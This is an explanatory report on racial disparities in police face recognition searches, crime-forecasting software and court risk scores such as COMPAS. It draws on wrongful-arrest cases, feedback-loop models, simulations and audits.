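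Some photograph always has the highest score, even when the culprit is not in the gallery. In that case, everyone on the list is innocent. A list of 50 different people includes at least 49 who are not the culprit. Some systems return a fixed number of faces, however low the scores. Others let police set a threshold so that the software lists only scores above it, and a search may then return nobody.

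Police sometimes report the score as a percentage, which is easy to misread. The score measures only how close two templates are. A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, explains in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) for Robert Dillon, a Florida man suing over his arrest. The chance that a candidate is the culprit also depends on whether the culprit is in the gallery and how many lookalikes it contains.

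### How many innocent people a search returns

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. On average,

number of false candidates = number of other people's photos in the gallery × false match rate

Searches of large galleries return false candidates even when the software is very accurate. Florida's FACES system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that gallery would return 38 or 39 wrong photographs on average.

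The false match rate can differ by race, and so can the share of people whose photos are in the gallery. Suppose a state has 4 million white and 1 million Black residents, and police search a gallery of arrest photos that has one photo per person and over-represents Black people. For simplicity, assume that the software only confuses people of the same race.

| | Search for a white suspect | Search for a Black suspect |
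|---|---|---|
| Photos of people of that race | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Share of that race's residents in the gallery | 15% | 40% |
| False match rate | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Average number of false candidates | 6 | 12 |
| Chance that a given innocent resident of that race is one of them | 1.5 in a million | 12 in a million |

An innocent Black resident is eight times as likely to come up in a search for a Black suspect as an innocent white resident is in a search for a white one. The software's false match rate is 3 times as high for Black people, and Black residents are about 2.7 times as likely to be in the gallery. If developers reduced both false match rates to 1 in 100,000, a search for a Black suspect would return 4 false candidates, fewer than a search for a white suspect. But each innocent Black resident would still be about 2.7 times as likely to come up as an innocent white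 resident, because Black residents would still be more likely to be in the gallery.

Supporters of the technology see the use of arrest photos as a safeguard. According to *AI facial recognition tech leads to wave of lawsuits from Black plaintiffs* (Thanawala, 2023), they argue that the vast majority of the images searched are mugshots, not licence photos or random pictures. Searching mugshots does protect people whom police have never arrested, but it also concentrates the risk of wrongful arrest on groups whom police arrest more often, including people who were never convicted.

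### Error rates since 2018

The best-known figures on race and face software come from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and about lighter-skinned men no more than 0.8% of the time. This was strong evidence that developers had neglected darker-skinned women, but the study did not test identification, so it did not measure how often a police search would pick out the wrong person.

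The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. NIST also searched 1.6 million FBI arrest photos and found more false positives for Black women. Not every algorithm had this problem in searches, and those whose error rates varied least between groups were also among the most accurate.

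The best algorithms have since improved. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, most algorithms have shown bias in NIST's tests, but the top-ranked ones show very small differences between groups in the latest results. Face recognition therefore need not be less accurate for Black people, but a police force may be using an older or weaker algorithm.

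In December 2025, the UK government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software that British police had until recently used to search the national database of custody photographs. At one of the settings tested, searches for people whose photographs were not in the set being searched produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. The government said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

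A higher threshold would have reduced the false matches, but it would also have given investigators fewer leads. The Guardian reported that police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision when forces complained. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. It makes far fewer false matches per face than searches of national galleries because watchlists are much smaller. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the system used by London's Metropolitan Police and by South Wales Police. An appeal court had earlier faulted South Wales Police under British equality law for not checking for racial bias. At the recommended threshold, the software falsely matched about 1 in 6,000 passers-by against a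 watchlist of 10,000 people, and about 1 in 60,000 against one of 1,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant racial difference at that threshold, but at lower thresholds Black people were more likely to be falsely matched.

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces and recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Ten alerts are too few to compare racial groups reliably, and the number for each group also depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlist. The system passed its laboratory test, but eight out of ten is still a reason to keep checking it.

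Results from clear photographs may also understate errors in American investigations, which often start with poor images. Aman Bhatta and colleagues found in 2024 that blurring a probe image or lowering its resolution could sharply increase false identifications in one-to-many searches. With these degraded images, the differences between men and women were much larger than those between Black and white people. NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, cited the study in an Ohio court brief.

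### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police later used face recognition to compare a still from the shop's security video with a set of photos that included driver's licence photos. The search returned an old licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit suburbs. TechYes reports that Williams was driving home from work at the time of the theft. The state police warned Detroit's officers that the result was not probable cause, the level of evidence the US Constitution requires for an arrest.

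A Detroit detective put the licence photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the video. She picked Williams, and police used her choice to get a warrant.

Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters. During questioning, they showed him a picture of the thief, and he held it next to his face to show that they were different people. Police still held him for about 30 hours in total. Prosecutors dropped the case and later apologised, and the police department acknowledged "sloppy investigative work".

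The line-up mostly repeated the evidence from the face recognition search, because the software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the thief. Police normally choose the other photographs in a line-up, called fillers, because they resemble the software's candidate, so the fillers will usually look less like the thief than the candidate does. A witness who looked for the closest resemblance to the man in the video would therefore pick Williams much more often than the one time in six expected from random guessing, whether or not he was guilty.

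Yu and Wessler of the ACLU write that line-ups of this kind contributed to at least seven wrongful arrests. In other cases, an officer simply compared the two photographs and agreed with the software. According to Dillon's lawyers, even professional face examiners made errors about 30% of the time in simulated face recognition tasks.

### The known cases by race

Counts of known cases differ by source. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) cited a Washington Post count of at least eight in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave at least nine as of March 2026, while Yu and Wessler listed 14 a month later. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the total at 15 by June. Two cases reported since then, one in Florida and one in Kentucky,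 bring it to 17.

These totals do not show that errors are becoming more common, because some cases take years to emerge. Maryland police obtained the warrants that led to Kimberlee Williams's arrest in 2021, but the case became public only in April 2026. Other cases are probably still unknown outside the police, since officers often do not tell the court or the defendant that they used face recognition.

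Nine of the 15 people on the ACLU's June list are Black: Nijeer Parks, Michael Oliver, Robert Williams, Christopher Gatlin, Alonzo Sawyer, Randal Reid, Porcha Woodruff, Trevis Williams and Jalil Richardson. At least three are white, including Kimberlee Williams and Dillon. The man in the Kentucky case is also Black.

Black people make up about 14% of the US population and 60% of the June list, but this disparity does not measure bias in the software. Police in Detroit, where most residents are Black, made three of the 15 arrests. Differences in whom police search for, whose photographs they hold and whose cases reach a lawyer could also affect the disparity. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how many searches police ran for suspects of each race and how often those searches led to a wrongful arrest, but no national figures exist.

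### Randal Reid's settlement

Reid's case shows how the use of face recognition can stay hidden. In November 2022, police in Georgia stopped him on his way to his mother's home and arrested him on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, where a detective had been investigating the theft of expensive handbags. Reid had never been to Louisiana. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, the only basis for identifying him was a match from Clearview AI, a commercial face recognition service. The detective's sworn statement did not mention the match and instead cited "a credible source".

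A detective in Baton Rouge then relied on that identification to obtain a second warrant against Reid for a similar theft. Both warrants rested on the same false match, though anyone who saw them might have thought that two investigations had independently identified him. The Jefferson Parish sheriff's office also obtained and later withdrew warrants against two other people for the original theft.

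Reid's family hired a lawyer in Louisiana, who sent the sheriff's office photographs and videos of Reid. According to Reid's lawsuit, the man in the security footage was much heavier and did not have Reid's mole. Reid was released after six days. He told Thanawala that he wondered what would have happened if he could not have afforded a lawyer.

The sheriff's office paid Reid $200,000 in a 2025 settlement without admitting fault. His lawyers argued that racial bias in the software had probably contributed to the error, but because the case settled, no court ruled on that claim. In a memo soon after the arrest, a deputy chief reminded commanders that a match was only a lead and that an arrest needed further evidence.

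### Arrests linked to Jacksonville

Dillon's case began in November 2023, when a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. Much of what is publicly known about the investigation comes from Dillon's complaint, so the following details are allegations.

An officer photographed a computer screen playing the restaurant's security footage. The man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features", apparently without saying how many other candidates there were. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

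The Jacksonville Beach officer in charge phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to the city and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. More than two months after the incident, she picked Dillon from a line-up and said she was completely sure. The officer also checked licence plate cameras, which had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. In his warrant application, he omitted Dillon's denial, the camera results and the manager's statement that the suspect was a regular, and he presented the line-up as if it confirmed the software's result.

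A deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024, and News4JAX (2026) obtained video of the arrest. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he sent them text messages indicating he had spent the day of the crime at work, according to Biometric Update.

Dillon is white, and his case weakens the claim that racial bias explains every wrongful arrest, because a bad photograph and a careless investigation were apparently enough to put him in jail. Biometric Update suggests that more cases like his could weaken the argument that face recognition is racially biased, but such cases do not show that Black and white people face equal risk. In the example of the two groups above, each search for a white suspect returned six innocent white people, even though an innocent Black person's risk was eight times as high. Deciding whether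 software is biased requires error rates for each group, which a single case does not provide.

Jalil Richardson, a Black father of ten from Charlotte, North Carolina, spent much longer in jail. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville discovered that a car he had bought from a stranger in a supermarket car park was stolen. Police compared security footage with Richardson's photo, and the buyer picked him from a line-up. Richardson's wife said in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* that an officer had cited an "85%" match as the reason for the charges.

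Richardson spent 33 days in a North Carolina jail and about 50 more in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2026. Timecards showed he had been at work nearly 400 miles away. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that face recognition was only one factor in the investigation, according to *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest* (Oladeji, 2026). In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, the office called the software "just one tool in a large toolbox". Police also had the buyer's identification of Richardson, but if they put him in the line-up because of the face recognition search, that identification was not independent of the search.

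Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported another Jacksonville case in September. The man, whom Payne calls Nick, lost $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, writes that the recurring fault is that officers treated candidates from a face recognition search as probable cause instead of as leads to investigate.

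Concerns about Jacksonville's searches go back to 2015, when detectives looking for the seller of $50 worth of crack cocaine searched FACES with a poor photograph. Dillon's lawyers say the software gave its result a low confidence rating, but an analyst told officers that Willie Allen Lynch was the likely seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false, and the courts denied him the records he wanted in order to challenge it. His case is not on the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests.

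### Four places where an investigation can fail

A wrongful arrest after a false face recognition match also depends on how people choose the photograph, interpret the result and decide whether to investigate further. Better software would correct only some of the failures that lead to these arrests.

| Failure | Example | Effect of more accurate software |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm gives an innocent person a high score | Every known case | Fewer false matches, but someone still ranks first if the culprit is not in the gallery |
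| The probe image is poor | Dillon's lawyers allege that police used a photograph of a screen | May cope better with poor images, but cannot recover all the missing detail |
| The line-up depends on the search | Robert Williams | None once an innocent lookalike is in the line-up |
| Police do not check other evidence | Reid was in Georgia at the time of the Louisiana theft | None once police have accepted a false match |

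Police often made arrests despite obvious physical differences between the person and the suspect. Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, and the suspect did not. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking. In Parks's case, according to Yu and Wessler, New Jersey police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

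Investigators made almost no checks in Kimberlee Williams's case. A bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to a national email list, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. Detectives in three Maryland counties obtained warrants after comparing the photographs themselves. Williams was in Oklahoma when the frauds took place, and her social media posts would have helped prove it. She spent six months in jail. Because Williams is white, her case, like Dillon's, supports the conclusion that failures to investigate can harm anyone the software wrongly suggests. If the software or the gallery makes false matches more common for Black people, those failures will harm Black people more often.

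### Police rules and the Kentucky ruling

Most of the police policies in these cases say that a match is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach's policy calls results "strictly investigative leads", but Dillon's lawyers say it does not tell officers how to confirm one. It also sets no standard for the quality of the probe image. A policy like this prohibits an arrest based on a match alone, but an officer can satisfy it by showing the matched photo to a witness.

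Detroit adopted a stricter rule in 2024 as part of its settlement with Robert Williams. Its officers can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar state law. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology altogether.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated face recognition match. The case concerned Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque in Florence, Kentucky. According to the AI Incident Database, he spent more than two weeks in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska.

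The search returned photos of two different men, so at least one match had to be wrong, according to a newsletter's summary of the lawsuit, *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026). One was an old booking photo of Osorio and the other came from a stranger's Facebook profile. Osorio alleges that Detective Ryan Kilmer chose him without further investigation and told the court only that he had used "investigatory tools".

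Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith refused. He wrote that police cannot arrest someone because of "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials who have not violated a clearly established right, at this stage of the lawsuit. A judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Osorio still has to prove them. Other courts do not have to follow the decision.

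The ruling may not help people whom a witness picked from a line-up after a false match. In 2025, Judge Judith Levy, a federal judge in Michigan, dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the Detroit officer who had prepared her arrest warrant. Levy called the arrest and Woodruff's ten hours in jail "troubling for many reasons", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). But she found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Police had both a match and a witness's choice from a line-up, a combination Detroit no longer accepts as enough for a warrant.

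## Crime forecasts built on police records

Some police software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Both kinds of forecast usually rely on police records, which depend partly on where officers patrol and whom they arrest. A forecast can therefore send officers back to places they already watch, where they record more crime, which can make the forecast look accurate. Simulations show how this feedback loop could harm Black neighbourhoods, but a trial in Los Angeles found no racial difference in arrests, and a 2026 simulation of Baltimore had mixed results.

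### From recorded crimes to a patrol map

PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of place-based forecasts, divided a city into boxes 500 feet on each side and marked the riskiest ones on a map for each shift. Its designers borrowed the method from models of earthquake aftershocks, because burglars often return to the same area. The expected rate of crime in a box on day t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

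where μ is the box's background rate and each tᵢ is the date of an earlier recorded crime there. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, and ω sets how quickly its effect fades.

Suppose box A has a background rate of 0.10 burglaries a day and box B has 0.11, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1. Box B ranks higher until someone reports a burglary in A, since an unreported burglary does not change the map. The day after the report, A's rate is 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or 0.127, and A stays ahead of B for ten days if no one reports another burglary in either box.

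Racial differences in policing can affect the forecasts through the police records, even though PredPol's formula does not use race. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol said that leaving race out "eliminates the possibility" of civil rights violations seen with other forecasting tools.

### What police records measure

A crime enters police records if someone reports it and the police accept the report, or if an officer discovers it. Victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that police hear about, and officers at the scene report about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Many victims never call the police, and research cited in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) found that people's willingness to report depends more on seeing the police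 as just and legitimate than on seeing them as effective.

Police records are more complete for some crimes than others. In a 2018 US survey, victims said police had learned of 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so records of it depend heavily on where officers look.

Crime reporting is not always lowest in Black communities. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black people on other Black people, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations of offender and victim. Police records could therefore overstate or understate crime in a Black neighbourhood relative to a white one, depending on the type of crime.

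### A mathematical model of the feedback loop

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled the loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a crime record, red for district A and black for district B. One officer covers both districts. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour, but nobody records crime in the other district.

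Suppose the two districts have equal crime, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The next record comes from A with probability 0.6, so A's expected share of the records afterwards is

(0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) / 101 = 60.6 / 101 = 60%

The same calculation applies after every new record, so the expected split stays at 60 to 40. In a single run, the split drifts by chance before settling, usually within about five points of where it started. The correct split is 50 to 50, so on average the loop neither corrects the original error nor makes it worse.

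The result is different if the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them to B, but in the long run B gets all of them. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the next record comes from B with probability

(40 × 0.11) / (60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.11) = 42.3%

This is higher than B's 40% share of the balls, so B's share tends to keep growing, even after it passes A's. The same would happen if crime were equal but officers searched people more readily in B, because the urn changes only when officers discover crime.

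With rates this close, the drift is so slow that, ignoring chance, B would take about 6,800 new records to catch up with A. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and let old records expire. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them.

Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. If reports matched true crime and counted as much as officers' discoveries, the model's formula would send about 60% of patrols to the busier Oakland area, only three percentage points too many. The feedback loop is therefore a much greater problem for crimes that police mostly discover themselves.

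Police could correct the loop by discarding some records of crimes their officers discover. Suppose officers spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and find a crime on 10% of days in each. They record nine crimes in A and one in B. If they discard 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, an average of 0.9 records remains for each district. This correction worked in the simulations, but it assumes that residents' reports reflect true crime.

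### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records. They first estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

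The researchers then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This disparity came from the original records, before any feedback. In a second simulation, officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and its forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in those places.

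PredPol replied that it did not use arrests or drug offences in its forecasts, so the study does not show what its customers' maps looked like. Drug users may also commit offences away from home. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Oakland researchers' group, HRDAG, responds that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that if targeted patrols find extra crime, even records that start out representative will become unrepresentative.

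### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers in a division received a map with 20 target boxes chosen by either a human analyst or a PredPol-type algorithm. The method was assigned at random, and officers did not know which had been used. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

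The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts' maps. Inside the target boxes, police made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days, but the algorithm had chosen boxes with more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. The researchers had ties to PredPol, but random assignment makes this good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps did not change the racial make-up of arrests.

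The trial could not show that either kind of map was fair. If the analyst and the algorithm both relied on records that exaggerate crime in a Black neighbourhood, 60 of every 100 people arrested might be Black whichever map officers used. The trial would then find no difference between the maps, even if only 40 of every 100 offenders were Black. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. The Oakland study compared targeting with estimated drug use, so it could detect an error that the algorithm and a human analyst might share.

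The trial also counted arrests, so it could have missed extra stops and searches. The two kinds of day alternated at random in the same divisions, so the trial did not compare the long-term effects of relying on one method. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to forecasts based on reported property crime and are more pessimistic about forecasts based on arrests or on offences that police can choose whether to pursue.

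The loop also depends on whether patrols find crime or deter it. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots, while police made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, which would add little to the records. But a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that forecasts reduced crime.

### Forecasts based only on victims' reports

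Using only victims' reports would exclude crimes that officers discover, but the data would still not be representative. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 people. Between 13% and 33% of victims reported the crime, depending on the district. The researchers generated six years of crimes, removed those that victims would not have reported, and trained a model like PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model selected 50 hot spots, each one kilometre square.

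| District | Residents who were victims in six months | Victims who reported the crime | Predicted hot spots as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20.4% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126.1% |

Usaquén had the highest rate of victimisation in the city and the lowest rate of reporting, so the model missed most of the hot spots there. A simple moving average made similar errors, which suggests that they came from the data. The simulation did not model patrols, so it had no feedback. It did not measure race either, but it shows that residents who distrust the police could lose protection.

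Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate mostly corrected the number of hot spots, but they were often in the wrong squares because reports were missing at random within districts. The correction also requires local reporting rates, which police rarely know. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's records with those of similar areas. This could flag unusual reporting, but it cannot show how much crime goes unreported.

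### The Baltimore simulation

Police have long used simpler maps of recent crime, so the practical question is often whether forecasting is worse than what it replaces. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm in Baltimore with hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crimes cluster. The maps used records from either the past month or a year or more. The one-month map is closest to ordinary hot-spot policing.

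The simulation used real crime records and ran for 300 days from January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes. The next day's map used the crimes that officers detected and, in some settings, a random 40% that residents reported. The researchers tested eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

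PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when the researchers compared shares of police, and in six when they compared police with recorded crime. But inequality grew over time in more settings under PredPol than under the one-month map.

| Type of inequality | Settings in which it grew: PredPol | One-month hot-spot map | Long-history hot-spot map |
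|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, share of police | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol on most measures, although the racial gap in police shares usually grew fastest under the one-month map. By the last day, the long-history map was the most accurate in six settings. PredPol's advantage might therefore disappear over a longer period, but the simulation did not run long enough to show this.

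The direction of the racial bias depended on the crimes in the data. PredPol moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used assault records, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes. With all crimes included, most of the places it over-policed most often were also White. Semsar and colleagues count a place as over-policed when its share of police exceeds its share of crime. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations, so moving patrols towards White neighbourhoods narrowed the racial gap in some settings.

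These results are useful for comparing methods, but they cannot show which Baltimore neighbourhoods have too many police. The simulation treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. If earlier policing had made the records overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods, extra patrols there would look justified. The simulation also assumed that crimes were reported at the same rate everywhere and that police presence did not deter crime.

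### Chicago's list of people

In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, and warned him not to commit further crimes. Lum and Isaac write that he had no violent criminal record. He was on a list of about 400 people whom a model had identified as likely to be involved in violence.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the list had grown to include scores for 399,412 people by July 2018. The models estimated the chance that someone would shoot a person or be shot within 18 months. The factors they used included age at latest arrest, past arrests and experience as a victim. Anyone police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received a score, while someone who had been shot but never arrested did not.

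A high score could mean that a person needed protection or posed a threat. Police used the scores to help choose people for social services, but the scores could also be used in a programme for prosecuting repeat offenders. People warned by police because of their scores could face harsher charges if arrested again. The models counted arrests even when the person was acquitted or the charges were dropped. Arrests can also be the outcome that court risk scores are trained to predict.

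The scores were not updated from August 2016 until January 2019. One district commander thought about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, but police had confirmed gang membership for only 16.3%. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

The ACLU of Illinois said people of colour were overrepresented in the databases. The inspector general found that the demographics of people with scores matched those of people arrested in the city, so any racial disparity in arrests carried over to the list. The inspector general did not test whether the scores were less accurate for Black people, or whether police attention to people with high scores led to more arrests.

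### Chicago's gunshot sensors

Gunshot sensors detect possible shootings as they happen, but the alerts can influence how police treat a neighbourhood. Chicago's system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones to locate sounds that an algorithm identifies as possible gunfire. A company employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert police. The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime* reports that the sensors were in mainly Black and brown communities.

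*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The office could link 1,056 alerts to stops of 1,740 people. Officers recovered a gun after 152 of those 1,056 alerts.

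The other alerts were not necessarily false, because a shooting may leave no evidence that police can find. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the review examined police use of the system and relied on incomplete data. The inspector general also criticised the police department's record-keeping, according to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*. Sensors can detect crimes that residents don't report, and the review cites research from Washington, DC, in which only 12.4% of shooting incidents led to an emergency call about gunfire.

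The review also found that frequent alerts had changed how some officers saw and treated people in an area. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert in the data, and many of those sampled referred to the general number of alerts nearby. Someone could therefore attract suspicion partly because the city had put sensors in their neighbourhood. The review did not compare stops by race, so it does not show how much this affected Black residents.

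### Forecasting tools in use now

There seems to be no public list of the forecasting tools that American or British police use today. The AI Incident Database reports that PredPol's forecasts may have affected patrols for more than one in 33 US residents between 2018 and 2021, but that figure does not show how many forces still use such software. Baltimore began using forecasting tools around 2018, according to Semsar and colleagues.

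British police are also adopting more AI, but forces do not have to disclose their tools in the government's register of algorithms. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, report that the register contained only two police entries as of 2025. They asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to assess possible uses of AI. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping considered it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated predictions about individuals rejected them. The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, bans some police uses of AI.

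## Criminal risk scores and conflicting measures of fairness

Chicago's police scored people partly by their past arrests, and many American courts score defendants in a similar way. In 2016, reporters found that a widely used court score, COMPAS, wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that flagged defendants of both races went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both findings were correct, and researchers have proved that a score can rarely meet both measures of fairness at once. Both sides also relied on arrest records, which reflect policing as well as crime.

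### What the scores predict

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, it uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, told the reporters that its formula considers education and employment, but kept the exact calculation secret.

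The main COMPAS score estimates the risk that someone will commit a new offence within two years. It runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Separate scores cover violent crime and failure to appear in court.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is simpler, and its formula is public. It uses age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of American jurisdictions give judges its ratings soon after an arrest. Each jurisdiction uses its own rules to turn the ratings into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail, and judges can ignore the recommendation.

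Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Pennsylvania and Virginia allow judges to consider risk scores at sentencing. A mistakenly high score can therefore contribute to weeks in jail without a conviction or to a longer sentence.

### The dispute over Broward County

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. It then searched public records for new arrests, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any medium or high score as a flag. The table covers the Black and white defendants in its two-year analysis.

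| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
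| Share of flagged defendants with a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

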